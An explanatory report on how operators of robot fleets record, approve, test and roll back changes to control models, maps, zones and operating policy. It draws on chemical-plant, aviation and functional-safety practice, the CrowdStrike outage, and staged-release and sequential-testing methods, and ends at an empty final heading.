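# Change management and rollback rights for fleets of deployed robots

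## What is being governed when robots work in a fleet?

A robot fleet is a group of robots that run under common software and rules, often at several sites. In warehouses and factories, these are mostly wheeled machines that carry or tow goods, some with an arm and a gripper, and a few firms have begun to try out humanoids. After the robots arrive, manufacturers keep sending out new software and newly trained models, site staff redraw maps when the racking moves, and managers change the rules on where a robot may drive and how fast. Change management is the set of procedures for proposing, assessing, approving and releasing such changes. Airlines and chemical plants had formal procedures of this kind long before warehouses had robots. Rollback means returning a robot or a fleet to an earlier version known to work.

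A fleet involves three parties: the manufacturer that makes the robots, the integrator that installs them for a particular task, and the operator that runs them at a site. The American safety standards for mobile robots, the R15.08 series, follow the same split. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, Part 1 addresses the manufacturer, Part 2 (2023) covers robots adapted to an application and a site, including fleets, and Part 3 (2026) describes the responsibilities of the user, meaning the operator. A3 (2026), the trade association that develops the series, published Part 3 last, in April. Its subjects include management of change, both for the robot application and for its surroundings. The standards for industrial robot arms had a similar gap. According to The Robot Report, American and Canadian experts wrote a separate part of the US standard, approved in October 2025, to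 address user requirements that the ISO standards did not cover.

Robot fleets are growing. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to deploy up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Joint trials begin in 2027, and a first deployment in North America should follow late that year. The rest depends on agreed targets for productivity and safety. GXO would take the robots as a service, which usually means the manufacturer owns and maintains them while the customer operates them, so the roles of manufacturer and operator would overlap from the first day.

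Boston Dynamics' Stretch, a mobile robot that unloads trailers and containers, is already in daily commercial use. It had moved 1 million boxes by the end of August 2023 (Boston Dynamics, 2023). The company told Robotics & Automation News that the total had passed 50 million by early December 2026 and was growing by about 800,000 a week in North America and Europe (*Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes*, 2026). DHL, one of its customers, has deployed more than 7,500 robots of various makes, according to Automated Warehouse's *DHL buying 1,000+ Stretch robots from Boston Dynamics*. An operator like DHL has to manage changes from several manufacturers, each with its own release schedule.

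### The layers that can change

"The software" of a robot is really a stack of separate things, and different people change them.

| Layer | What it contains | Who normally changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related control system | Certified hardware and software that stops or limits the robot whatever its other software commands | Manufacturer; integrator for settings that depend on the site |
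| Navigation and perception software | Programs that locate the robot, recognise obstacles and plan a path | Manufacturer |
| Control model | A trained neural network that turns sensor readings into motion | Manufacturer, or a model supplier working through it |
| Maps and zones | The floor plan the robot steers by, and areas with rules attached | Integrator at installation, operator afterwards |
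| Fleet-manager settings | Task assignment, traffic priorities, charging, links to other systems | Operator, with help from the integrator or software supplier |
| Operating policy | Rules on what robots may do, where, and under whose authority | Operator, within the manufacturer's limits |

The right-hand column describes custom, and a contract can change any entry. No common technical standard fixes these entries either. The best-known interface for mixed fleets is VDA 5050, a voluntary specification from the German car industry's association. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) covers the messages between robots and the fleet manager, the software that assigns tasks and directs traffic. The association states that the document is not a safety standard and does not allocate responsibilities among operators, integrators, manufacturers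 and suppliers of fleet software.

Changes to the manufacturer's layers can alter a robot considerably. In the months after the first Stretch robots reached customers, Boston Dynamics widened the range of boxes they could handle and made them faster and more reliable. An engineer can point to the lines that changed in ordinary navigation software. But retraining a control model changes a very large number of numerical weights at once, and nobody can tell from reading them which movements will change.

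Maps and zones change more often and less formally. VDA 5050 gives each map an area identifier and a version number. The fleet manager instructs a robot to download a new version from a server, which doesn't affect the map in use, and then sends a separate command to enable it. Enabling one version disables any other version of the same area. Zones lie on top of the map. A robot may not enter a blocked zone, must request permission to enter a release zone, and must slow to the limit before entering a speed zone. Only the fleet manager may change or distribute a set of zones, and any edit requires a new identifier, so two different sets never share one.

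The fleet manager is itself a product with settings. Orbit, the fleet manager that Boston Dynamics (2026) sells with Stretch for case picking, offers live maps and dashboards and connects to the customer's warehouse management system. VDA lists temporary changes to the maximum speed among a fleet manager's ordinary functions, so a supervisor can change how fast robots drive without a software release.

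Operating policy needs no code, but it can matter as much as the rest. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* describes a 2018 accident at a New Jersey fulfilment centre, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. According to the article, the robot did what its designers intended, but the safety system had never accounted for its load. A rule about which goods robots may handle would have changed only the operating policy.

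### Why the safety system stands apart

On a typical mobile robot, the safety-related control system consists of laser scanners that monitor an area around the machine, a safety controller, and a circuit that cuts or limits power to the drives. When a person steps into the monitored area, this system triggers a protective stop without involving the navigation software. For Stretch, Boston Dynamics mounts some of the safety equipment on a telescopic conveyor or supplies it as a folding fence, rather than putting it on the robot.

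Michael Bearman argues for this arrangement in EHS Today. He is chief administrative and safety officer at the robot maker Vecna Robotics, a post that MarketScale's *Robot Safety Is a Survival Skill, Not a Perk* confirms. He starts from the premise that AI navigation will sometimes misread a scene. If the stopping function relies on the same reading, it fails at the same moment, with a vehicle of perhaps 3,000 pounds moving among people. He concludes that the stop should follow fixed logic that engineers can verify, and behave predictably when parts of it break. Safety engineers use a performance level to rate how reliably a safety function works, including under fault conditions. Bearman has a commercial interest in how customers judge robots, and his article gives no accident rates comparing the two designs. His reasoning holds up without them because it needs only the premise that learned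 systems make some errors nobody predicted, which few engineers would dispute.

The second benefit matters more for change management. If the safety system really is independent, a manufacturer can replace the control model every month without having to check again that the robot will stop for a person. Without that independence, every retraining is a change to a safety function.

The safety system's independence has limits, though, because the system relies on assumptions about the rest of the robot, the simplest of which is its speed. A robot moving at speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a*, needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 1.2 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second and about 1.9 metres from 2 metres per second. If an integrator sized the watched area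 for the lower speed and a supervisor later raises the limit in the fleet manager, the robot may detect a person and brake but still hit them. A safety system that enforces its own speed limit, rather than relying on the fleet manager to do so, avoids this problem.

Vendors are now also challenging the separation by building AI-based detection of people into the safety system itself. Dotson (2026) reported the launch of one such product on 22 June in *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap*. Its first adopter was Agility Robotics, whose humanoids work for GXO, Amazon and others. NVIDIA's most detailed example is an autonomous forklift loading a trailer. The forklift's own sensors tend to mistake the trailer walls and cargo for obstacles, so it crawls or halts. In NVIDIA's design, cameras fixed to the building watch the loading area, and an AI model detects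 and tracks people and vehicles. Another program combines the camera views and discards reports that arrive too late. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the loading area is empty, the system temporarily mutes the forklift's onboard safety system, then switches it back on as soon as a worker enters the area.

NVIDIA has kept part of the old separation. The final decision runs as a fixed set of states and transitions on a section of the chip that has its own power and clock and is physically isolated from the AI. A monitor also restores the onboard protection if it detects a blocked camera, a lost connection or unfamiliar lighting. But the isolated logic still relies on evidence from a neural network. Because the monitor looks for degraded images, it might not raise an alarm if the model fails to see a worker in a clear picture, and the scanner that would have caught the mistake is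 muted at that point. Several overlapping cameras make this less likely, but NVIDIA's account gives no rate of missed detections, so it is unclear by how much. The testing body TÜV Rheinland inspected a safety concept, not the system's record in service.

Bearman's "never" may prove too strong if such rates become available and are low enough. NVIDIA lets customers adapt the rules for combining camera reports, the test for late reports and the decision logic. At a site with this design, those settings and the detection model are already part of the safety function, so a new version of any of them needs the caution that people used to reserve for the scanner.

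### How a fleet differs from one machine

In a hypothetical fleet, one operator runs 300 mobile robots of the same make and model, 50 at each of six warehouses, two each in Germany, Ohio and California. The manufacturer has trained a new control model and offers it in an update that all 300 robots are due to receive. The safety-related control system is supposed to stay as it is.

Fleets cope well with faults that stay local. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a run in which 96 robots gathered training data for about seven hours. It counts 19 fault events, one every 22 minutes, yet after the median event the fleet completed 99 per cent as many task attempts as before, and never fewer than 88 per cent. Incidents took up 1.3 per cent of the robots' working hours. The exception came when a shared host computer ran out of memory and four robots stopped within two minutes of each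 other. None of these faults came from a bad update, so the run gives no direct evidence about one, but it does show the need to examine whatever the robots have in common. All 300 robots in the invented fleet would share the new control model, so if it is faulty, no unaffected robots remain to take over the work.

Rare faults also appear sooner in a larger fleet. Suppose each robot works 16 hours a day and the new model makes a dangerous movement once in 10,000 robot-hours on average. A single robot would make that movement about once in 625 days, and a month's trial on that robot would have a 95 per cent chance of missing it. The 50 robots in one warehouse would produce it roughly every twelve days, and the whole fleet roughly every two days.

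The 300 robots, however, are less alike than their shared model number suggests. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that robots of one model differ in camera placement, wear, controller gains (the settings for how strongly a motor corrects an error) and firmware, and that a better fleet average can hide a regression on one revision of a gripper. Suppose 30 of the 300 robots have an older camera mount, and every robot finishes 95 per cent of its tasks unaided before an update. If the update raises that rate to 97 per cent on 270 robots but lowers it to 85 per cent on the 30 with older mounts, the fleet average still rises to 95.8 per cent, and a manager who sees only the average would call the update a success.

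Sites also come to differ, partly through mechanisms that VDA 5050 permits for good reasons. Staff may enable a map directly on a robot when necessary, and the robot then reports the result. A set of zones refers to a map but not to a version of that map, so an old speed zone can stay in force at its old coordinates after someone has moved the aisle it protected. Some robots cannot process zones, and others support only certain types, which they report to the fleet manager. A robot that loses its connection continues its current order up to the last point the fleet manager has released. A robot may therefore follow a different rule from the one a supervisor entered, either temporarily or permanently.

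Even if the robots and their settings were identical, the buildings would differ. Part 1 of R15.08 calls for the manufacturer to document a specified operating environment, the conditions for which it designed the robot to run at acceptable risk. Part 3 calls for the user to manage changes in the current operating environment, which is the site as it is now, including any potholes, new racking or seasonal crowding since installation. The manufacturer of the hypothetical fleet will have tested its new control model against the specified environment, but the robots in Ohio will run it in the current one.

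## What must be recorded and approved before a change?

Chemical engineers call change management "management of change", and they trace much of it to a 1974 explosion at the Nypro works at Flixborough, England. HSE, the British workplace-safety regulator, gives the sequence in *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*. On 27 March, staff found that one of a row of reactors had cracked and was leaking cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. Managers removed the reactor and joined its neighbours with a 20-inch bypass pipe so that production could continue. Nobody made drawings of the modification, tested the pipe under pressure or did calculations for its bent shape. On 1 June the bypass ruptured, and the escaping vapour exploded and killed 28 workers. The official inquiry accepted a failure of the temporary pipe as the most likely immediate cause, according to Jenson, Lawford and colleagues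 in *Safety under scrutiny*, though HSE adds that a fire on a smaller pipe nearby may have set off the rupture.

Staff had made another unexamined change before the bypass. Mundy recounts in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that they sprayed cooling water on the reactor to dilute a small leak. An additive had made the water rich in nitrates, which corroded the shell until it cracked. Mundy doubts that a change procedure would have caught this unless the reviewers included both a chemist and someone who understood corrosion. The bypass also held for its first few weeks of operation, which was poor evidence that it was sound. Similarly, a redrawn map for robots may look as harmless as the cooling water did, and a few weeks without trouble are weak evidence that a change has no rare faults.

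### The American rule for chemical plants

Employers in the United States have had a legal duty to manage changes to processes that involve highly hazardous chemicals since OSHA, the federal workplace-safety regulator, issued *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). Paragraph (l) of the text in force, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119), requires written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect a hazardous process.

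Before any change, the procedure must address five matters: the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any modifications to operating procedures, how long the change will last, and who has to authorise it. The technical basis means the engineering grounds for believing that the change will work, which at Flixborough would have included calculations for the bent pipe. The time limit is important because, according to OSHA's guidance on the rule, temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent when nobody monitors them.

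Paragraph (l) then requires the employer to inform and train everyone whose work the change affects, including maintenance and contract staff, before the process restarts. The employer must also update the plant's safety information and operating procedures. If a modification is significant enough to alter the safety information, a separate review before start-up must confirm that the equipment matches its design and that training is complete.

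The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A fitter can swap a worn steel valve for another of the same specification without a change procedure, but needs one to fit a brass valve instead.

These requirements do not apply to robot operators as such. The rule covers processes that involve listed chemicals above set quantities, or 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid in one place. It would apply to a robot fleet only if changes to the fleet affected such a process. OSHA's *Robotics* states that there are "currently no specific OSHA standards for the robotics industry". An operator who adopts paragraph (l) for a warehouse is therefore doing so voluntarily.

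### What other industries add

Paragraph (l) regulates a single employer, whereas a robot fleet depends on several firms. American aviation law comes closer to that situation. 14 CFR Part 5, published by the Federal Aviation Administration as *Safety Management Systems* (2025), applies to airlines, charter operators and many aircraft manufacturers. These firms must carry out safety risk management for new systems, revisions of existing systems and new operational procedures. Their analysis must cover the system's purpose, operating environment, procedures, required people and equipment, and interfaces with other systems. Before a firm introduces a safeguard, it must judge whether the remaining risk will be acceptable. It must also name the levels of management that may accept risk.

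Two further duties in Part 5 would suit robot fleets. A firm that finds a hazard in its operating environment must notify any other firm that contributes to its safety and could deal with the hazard. It must also keep its risk records for as long as the safeguard remains relevant, which for a speed limit in a busy aisle could be the life of the building. Part 5 does not exempt like-for-like replacement, although people can still dispute what counts as a "revision".

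Functional-safety standards, which govern the electronics that keep machines safe, require more technical work. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries. Under IEC 61508, a modification begins with an authorised request that identifies the hazards it may affect, the proposed change and the reasons for it. Engineers then carry out an impact analysis to find which safety functions the change affects. If it affects any, they return to the appropriate design stage and repeat the work from there. Suppose new scanner firmware lengthens a robot's reaction time from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels another 15 centimetres before it brakes, so the engineers must recalculate the size of the monitored area and test the stop again.

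A new control model doesn't trigger this procedure if the safety-related control system is independent of it, but an impact analysis is still a good way to check that the safety system's assumptions hold.

### What the robot standards ask of users

The 2025 edition of R15.06, the American standard for industrial robot arms, added user requirements that the standard had long lacked. The Robotic Industries Association, now part of A3, had acknowledged the gap in its *Technical Report for Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (2019), which gave users guidance, including clauses on equipment modifications and change management, but could not impose requirements. According to Robotics & Automation News (2026), the new Part 3 covers operational procedures, risk management and continuing safety practices in robot cells. In *What Should Quality Professionals Know About the Updated U.S. Robot Safety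 Standard?*, A3's standards manager, Roush (2026), writes that the new edition "encourages" organisations to keep clear documentation, which may include risk assessments, validation procedures, system configurations, change-management documents and maintenance records. She gives software updates as one reason to keep systems traceable.

Part 3 of R15.08 extends management of change for mobile robots to the site itself (A3 summary, 2026), much as paragraph (l) covers the facilities around a chemical process. These standards are voluntary but have some legal weight. According to the trade magazine ISHN, R15.06 falls under OSHA's General Duty Clause, which obliges employers to provide a workplace free from recognised hazards. An operator who ignored a published standard might struggle to argue that nobody had recognised the hazard.

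OSHA's technical manual on robots, which is also not binding, gives more practical advice. It says employers should keep the risk assessment and review it if anyone changes the robot application. Similar applications in one plant should each have their own assessment, since one may be beside a wall and another beside a walkway, so a single assessment for six warehouses would not be enough. The manual also warns that an employer who integrates robots without outside help takes on the integrator's duties. An operator could easily overlook this when its own staff start adapting the software.

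### Can an update count as like-for-like?

OSHA's exemption depends on the design specification, and a manufacturer can reasonably argue that many updates meet it. If a technician replaces a broken computer and installs the same software with the same settings, the robot should behave as before. A patch that closes a security hole without changing how the robot drives arguably brings the robot up to its original specification. The manufacturer could even argue that monthly retraining of the control model is maintenance. If the specification sets limits on speed, load and braking, and separate hardware enforces those limits, then every model that works within them meets the specification.

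OSHA's own guidance supports the opposite answer, since it lists "computer program revisions" among the equipment changes that need managing. Retrained models are even harder to exempt than other program revisions because their specifications leave so much open. An inspector can check a new valve against its specified material, dimensions and pressure rating, but a control model's specification typically gives only a task and a success rate, which leaves most of its movements undefined. Two models may both finish 95 per cent of their tasks while one passes closer to people or tilts its load further on a turn. The enforced limits also don't protect against hazards that the safety system cannot sense, such as the contents of a punctured can.

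The second answer seems right for anything except an identical copy, which an engineer can verify by comparing files. A small patch to ordinary software might also qualify for the exemption if the specification covers the behaviour concerned and tests confirm it. Anyone claiming the exemption should still record the claim, because it is a judgement about safety.

Even without the exemption, not every patch needs a committee. OSHA's guidance allows a checklist reviewed by one authorised person where the impact is "minor and well understood". For complex changes, it suggests a hazard evaluation, with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. The impact of a retrained model may turn out to be minor, but it can't be well understood before the model is tested.

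### The version record

A change request has to identify what is on the robot now, which robot makers have not always found easy. One aim of *RoboDevOps*, a Fraunhofer IKS research project with the German robot maker Magazino from 2020 to 2022, was more control over which software runs on which robots. A version record lists exactly what is on one robot at a given time. For a robot in the hypothetical fleet, it might look like this.

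| Field | Example entry | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and hardware | Serial number 147, older camera mount | A model may suit one hardware revision and fail on another |
| Safety settings | Scanner firmware, monitored area, speed limit, checksum | The stopping calculation depends on them |
| Navigation software | Build 7.3.1 and its hash | A control model may work with only some builds |
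| Control model | Version 4.1, hash, parent model, training data | The number alone doesn't show how the model came about |
| Map | Area identifier, version 18 | Sites change maps often |
| Zone set | Identifier of the set in force | VDA 5050 doesn't tie a zone set to a map version |
| Fleet manager | Software version and saved settings | Supervisors can change speeds here |
| Operating policy | Version 30 | It determines which tasks and places the site allows |
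| Approval | Request number, approver, time of installation | It connects the robot's state to a decision |
| Previous record | Link to the last approved state | A rollback needs a known destination |

A hash or checksum is a short string that a computer calculates from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different string. OSHA's technical manual recommends monitoring the checksums of safety parameters as a quick way to see whether anyone has changed them since the last inspection. A match shows only that the settings are the same, so the checksum will still match if the integrator originally entered the wrong stopping distance.

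The operator needs to record both the state it approved for each robot and the state the robot reports. Software can compare the two records for all 300 robots every night and list the differences. Each difference is either an installation that failed halfway or a change that nobody approved, such as a map that staff enabled directly on a robot.

Operating policies can be managed like software code, which programmers keep in a version-control system that stores every earlier version of a file and records who changed it, when and why. Suppose version 30 of the policy at one Ohio warehouse limits robots to 1.5 metres per second in the packing aisles, and a shift manager wants 1.8. The manager drafts version 31, and the system displays the old and new lines side by side. The entry lists the manager as author, the site's safety engineer as reviewer, and version 30 as the predecessor. It also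 includes the date the rule takes effect and the reason for the change, which is a queue at the packing stations since the second shift began. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, stopping distance would rise from 1.2 to about 1.6 metres. A competent reviewer would refuse the change until someone had checked the scanner's monitored area, and an automatic test could reject the draft before it reached the reviewer.

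Version control protects only the file, so if a supervisor can still type a limit of 1.8 into the fleet manager, the robots' behaviour will come to differ from the written rule. The fleet manager should therefore take its limits from the approved file. Rules that people carry out, such as a ban on certain goods, also need the training that paragraph (l) requires.

### Tracing a control model to its data

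The control model's entry is harder to write than one for ordinary software, because the model's behaviour comes from its training data as well as its code. *RoboLineage* (2026) presents open-source software that keeps a history of both. AI agents review recordings of a robot's attempts at a task and sort them into those to use for training, those to reject and those to refer to a person. Before training starts, the system freezes the chosen recordings in a "dataset lock". After training, it links the model to that lock, to the parent model and to the revision of the training code. After trials, an evaluation summary lists successes, the phase in which each failure occurred, safety issues and any regression against earlier models. The last record is a decision to deploy the model, hold it, roll it back or collect more data. Fixed rules, rather than agents, check the format of the records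 and compare hashes. In principle, an investigator could trace a misbehaving model back to the recordings used to train it.

The evaluation used three combinations of robot and learning method. The system decided how to use each of 500 recorded attempts at 25 tasks, and 482 of its decisions matched the experts' consensus. Of the 194 recordings the experts rejected, about four entered the training set, compared with about 31 when a vision-language model judged the video directly. On eight other tasks, models trained on the system's selections succeeded 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with 93.1 per cent for an expert-managed workflow. Work other than collecting data fell from 89.7 to 13.7 minutes per session of 30 attempts. The records took up 68 kibibytes per attempt, compared with 72.6 mebibytes of raw data, so storage is hardly a reason to omit them.

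In one experiment, a planner that could consult the history of earlier rounds chose better data to collect next than one whose memory was reset. The final success rate was 83.3 per cent with the history and 70.0 per cent without it in a block-stacking task, and 78.9 and 66.7 per cent in a drawer-opening task.

These results support record-keeping as an aid to training but provide much less evidence about approval. *RoboLineage* tested the dataset locks and release records only in combination with the rest of the system, and no experiment had anyone trace or stop a faulty release. All the tasks involved manipulating objects in front of cameras. The experiments did not cover navigation or distributed fleets, and a warehouse operator with mobile robots at six sites deals with both.

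### A change request for 300 robots

Suppose the manufacturer's tests have shown that the new control model makes 270 robots in the hypothetical fleet work better but makes the 30 with older camera mounts work worse. The operator's request covers OSHA's five matters and its training duty, with additions from aviation and the robot standards.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change and purpose | Replace control model 4.1 with 4.2 on 270 robots, so that they need less help from staff |
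| Exclusion | The 30 robots with older camera mounts stay on 4.1 |
| Technical basis | The manufacturer retrained 4.1 on recordings of failed pick-ups; its training record is attached |
| Effect on safety | Safety settings stay the same, with checksums attached. Speed, load and braking stay within the limits behind the monitored area. New hazard: robots now approach some pallets from the walkway side |
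| Site conditions | Each of the six site managers lists differences from the manufacturer's specified environment |
| Procedures | New instructions for freeing a stuck robot, which now reverses before it calls for help |
| Training | Floor, maintenance and contract staff on every shift, before the model runs at their site |
| Duration | Permanent, with a review after 30 days |
| Version to return to | 4.1, with the navigation build it ran on |
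| Evidence | Test results for each hardware revision and each site |
| Legal check | Whether the update is a substantial modification at the two German sites |
| Authorisation | The fleet's safety manager accepts the risk; each site manager agrees the date |

The exclusion is the most useful line, and it appears only because the form requires results by hardware revision. Its drawback is that the operator must now run two control models, and engineers must test each later update against both groups of robots until someone replaces the old mounts.

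The operator will have most trouble with the technical basis, because only the manufacturer knows how it trained the model. OSHA's chemical rule requires employers to give the people who analyse hazards the information they need, even if it is a trade secret, but allows confidentiality agreements. An employer owes that duty to its own analysts, so a robot operator who wants a supplier's training records has to secure them in the contract. Without those records, the operator should enter "unknown" and rely more on its own tests to justify the change.

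Mundy recommends that the seniority of the approver match the risk that remains. A safety manager seems about right for this request. A site supervisor with a checklist could approve a corrected map label.

### Urgent fixes

Such paperwork can delay the repairs that matter most. If the model in service makes a dangerous movement somewhere in the fleet roughly every two days, as in the earlier example, a fix that waits two weeks for approval allows about seven more such movements. Mundy concedes that an inefficient procedure can delay safety improvements and tempt people to bypass it.

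But the Flixborough bypass was an urgent repair too. The managers chose it the day after they discovered the leaking crack, without knowing what had caused the crack. Some operating companies therefore let staff make emergency changes after a shortened procedure and carry out the fuller assessment at the first opportunity, according to Mundy. He says the shortened procedure must keep the core of the normal one, and people competent to judge the change must be available whenever the plant is running. Paragraph (l) makes no exception for emergencies, so a chemical plant can address the five matters quickly but must still do so before the change.

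For a robot fleet, the short version could fit on a page. A named person authorises the fix, gives the reason, lists the robots affected, confirms that the safety settings are unchanged, records the version to return to and tells the staff on shift. The full review might follow within three working days. If nobody completes it, parking the robots or limiting their speed is a safer default than letting the fix expire, which would return them to the version with the known fault. The same measures can protect people while engineers write the fix, which reduces the pressure to release it unexamined.

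An emergency path is also easy to abuse, since managers tend to think their own changes are urgent. Mundy suggests that plants count their temporary changes and how many are past their due date. An operator could likewise count emergency releases and overdue reviews. If a third of all updates go through the emergency path, the ordinary one is probably too slow. Mundy argues from case histories and established practice and gives no figures on how often emergency changes go wrong, so how long the short form should be is a matter of judgement.

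Staffing may be a harder problem than the form. Chemical plants and warehouses often run through nights and weekends without full engineering support. This operator has sites in Germany and California, which are nine hours apart for most of the year, so it could have a qualified engineer at work for most of the day. That engineer would still need someone on the floor at the other site to describe what the robots are doing.

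## How is a new version tested and released in stages?

The change request for control model 4.2 has a line for test results from each hardware revision and each site. Engineers fill it in gradually, because each kind of test costs more than the last and puts more people and goods at risk from a fault. They first compare files and specifications, then run the model in simulation. Next they do a shadow run, in which the model receives live inputs but has no control over the robot. A small group of robots then works with the model, and the rest follow in stages if those robots perform well. Software companies have long used this last part, called a staged release, for programs, but not always for the smaller files that programs depend on.

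### An update that skipped the stages

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system. According to its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, the company ran automated tests on new versions of the program, then released them to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could keep part of their fleet one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike released files of detection rules separately, without those stages. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike vice president, told a subcommittee of Congress that the company released such files 10 to 12 times a day, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*.

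On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed millions of Windows computers, and staff had to repair many of them by hand, as heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* (2025) recounts. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule introduced that February, which had 21 input fields although the program supplied only 20 values. This caused no problems for months because every rule of that type had a wildcard in the last field, so the program never looked up the missing value. A new rule in July had a specific criterion in that field, so the program tried to read a 21st value, ran past the end of the list in memory and crashed the computer.

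A validation program had checked the file against the definition with 21 fields and found nothing wrong. The automated tests of this rule type all used the wildcard, and the stress test had covered only an early example. Earlier rules of the same type had also worked in the field. If the company had released the file to a small group of computers first, those computers would have crashed almost immediately, and the company could have stopped the release.

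CrowdStrike now sends rule files to a small group first and then to larger and larger "rings", waiting at each step to collect data. Customers can choose where and when they receive the files. The company also corrected the count, made the program check the length of the list before reading it, and added tests with a real criterion in every field. According to VentureBeat's *How CrowdStrike's 78-minute outage reshaped enterprise cybersecurity*, the program can now detect repeated crashes of its own and switch to a safe mode.

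Robot fleets also have small files, namely maps, zone sets and speed settings. An operator who keeps the control model at version 4.1 but accepts every new map automatically has the same gap as a CrowdStrike customer who stayed one version behind. Three months after the outage, CISA (2024), the American cybersecurity agency, published a guide to safe software deployment with the FBI and Australia's cybersecurity agency. The guide recommends well-defined phases for all code and configuration changes. These phases can be short for a corrected map. In a warehouse with 50 robots, one could drive with the new map for an hour before the other 49 receive it.

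### Static checks and simulation

Before anything moves, a static check compares what a new model needs with what the robot provides. *Nautilus* (2026), a software framework for connecting learned models to robots, compares the names and data types of the sensor inputs, the shape of the commands, and the control mode, which determines what a command means. If a model sends 0.5 as an angle and the arm's controller treats it as a speed, the joint will keep turning. When the specifications disagree, *Nautilus* either inserts an adapter or blocks the run. Short trials then check that the model responds and that the values exchanged are finite numbers.

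Static checks are meant to catch mismatches like CrowdStrike's missing value, but CrowdStrike wrote its validator on the assumption that the program would supply all 21 values in the definition. So robot engineers should count the inputs that the navigation software actually sends rather than rely on its documentation.

Two models can pass the same static checks and still steer differently, so the next stage tests how the model behaves. Before its project with Fraunhofer IKS, Magazino had to test every software update in a specially equipped hall. The project moved much of this work into simulation and kept the hall for a limited number of critical scenarios. Simulation also allows tests that would be unsafe with real people, such as having a worker step out from behind a rack a thousand times at slightly different moments.

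However, a simulator contains only what someone has modelled, so it may lack the glare from shrink wrap or the dip in a worn floor. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, describes a method that pairs simulated trials with real ones to correct the simulator's bias. The method reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when the paired results correlate strongly, but not at all when the correlation is near zero. A manufacturer therefore needs some real trials to find out how far it can trust its simulator.

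### Comparing two models in few real trials

Trials on real robots are slow, and a small number of them gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. For a success rate near 50 per cent, *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, puts the uncertainty at about 30 percentage points either way after 10 trials and about 10 points after 100. *Physical AI* warns that a difference between 60 and 70 per cent over 20 trials may be noise. Even 20 successes in 20 trials give a 95 per cent lower bound of only 83.2 per cent on the true success rate.

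Engineers can learn more from each trial by giving both models the same starting arrangement of pallets and obstacles. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) explains that this removes the noise that arises when one model happens to get harder arrangements than the other. Testing still takes a lot of work, even when the difference between models is large. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that engineers need 57 matched pairs to distinguish two models that differ by 20 points.

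Another way to run fewer trials is to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Ordinary statistical tests don't suit this, because an engineer who checks the result after every trial and stops at the first good one will too often find an improvement that isn't real. Sequential tests correct for the repeated checks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced one called STEP for trials scored as pass or fail. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to graded scores, such as the share of a task's steps that the robot completes.

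Their test keeps a running total of evidence, *X*, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the engineer multiplies it by 1 + *ξ*(*r*₁ − *r*₀), where *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the new and old models' scores, each between 0 and 1. The engineer must choose the weight *ξ*, also between 0 and 1, before running the pair. For example, if the new model scores 0.8, the old one scores 0.4 and the weight is 0.5, the total is multiplied by 1.2. When the total reaches 20, the engineer stops and declares the new model better. If the new model is actually no better, the total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the engineer checks it.

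Snyder and colleagues applied the test to recorded trials of two models on five real-robot tasks, including slicing an apple and clearing a counter. The full plan was 50 trials of each model on each task, or 500 in all. With pass-or-fail scores, STEP reached a decision on two of the five tasks and used 376 trials. With graded scores, the new test reached a decision on four tasks and used 286 trials. The fifth task, which involved a bicycle rotor, remained undecided after all 100 of its trials. An older sequential method given the same graded scores needed only 260 trials, so on these tasks the reduction in trials came from the graded scores, not the new formula.

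A manufacturer could grade a pallet pick-up in the same way, with credit for finding the pallet, lining up, lifting, carrying and setting down. But a model that got further through the task would earn a higher grade even if it passed closer to people, so hard braking and close passes need separate counts. The tests also assume that trials are independent, which they often aren't in continuous operation, because a badly placed pallet makes the next job harder. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of factory tasks, recommends treating a whole run as the unit of evidence or accounting for the dependence between its jobs.

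### What a shadow run adds

In a shadow run at a working site, model 4.2 receives the same camera and scanner readings as 4.1, but only 4.1 controls the robot. Software records where their commands differ. This tests 4.2 under conditions the simulator lacks, such as the site's lighting, network delays, half-wrapped pallets and people. Engineers can count how often 4.2 would have entered a blocked zone or commanded a speed above the limit, without putting anyone at risk.

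A shadow run can show that versions 4.1 and 4.2 disagree, but often not which of them would have finished the job. Because 4.1 is driving, the next camera image shows the result of 4.1's movement. If 4.2 would have approached a pallet from the walkway side, the recording contains that first decision but not what would have followed. A shadow run also needs enough computing power to run both models at once, or recordings that 4.2 can process later.

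### An experiment with deliberately faulty upgrades

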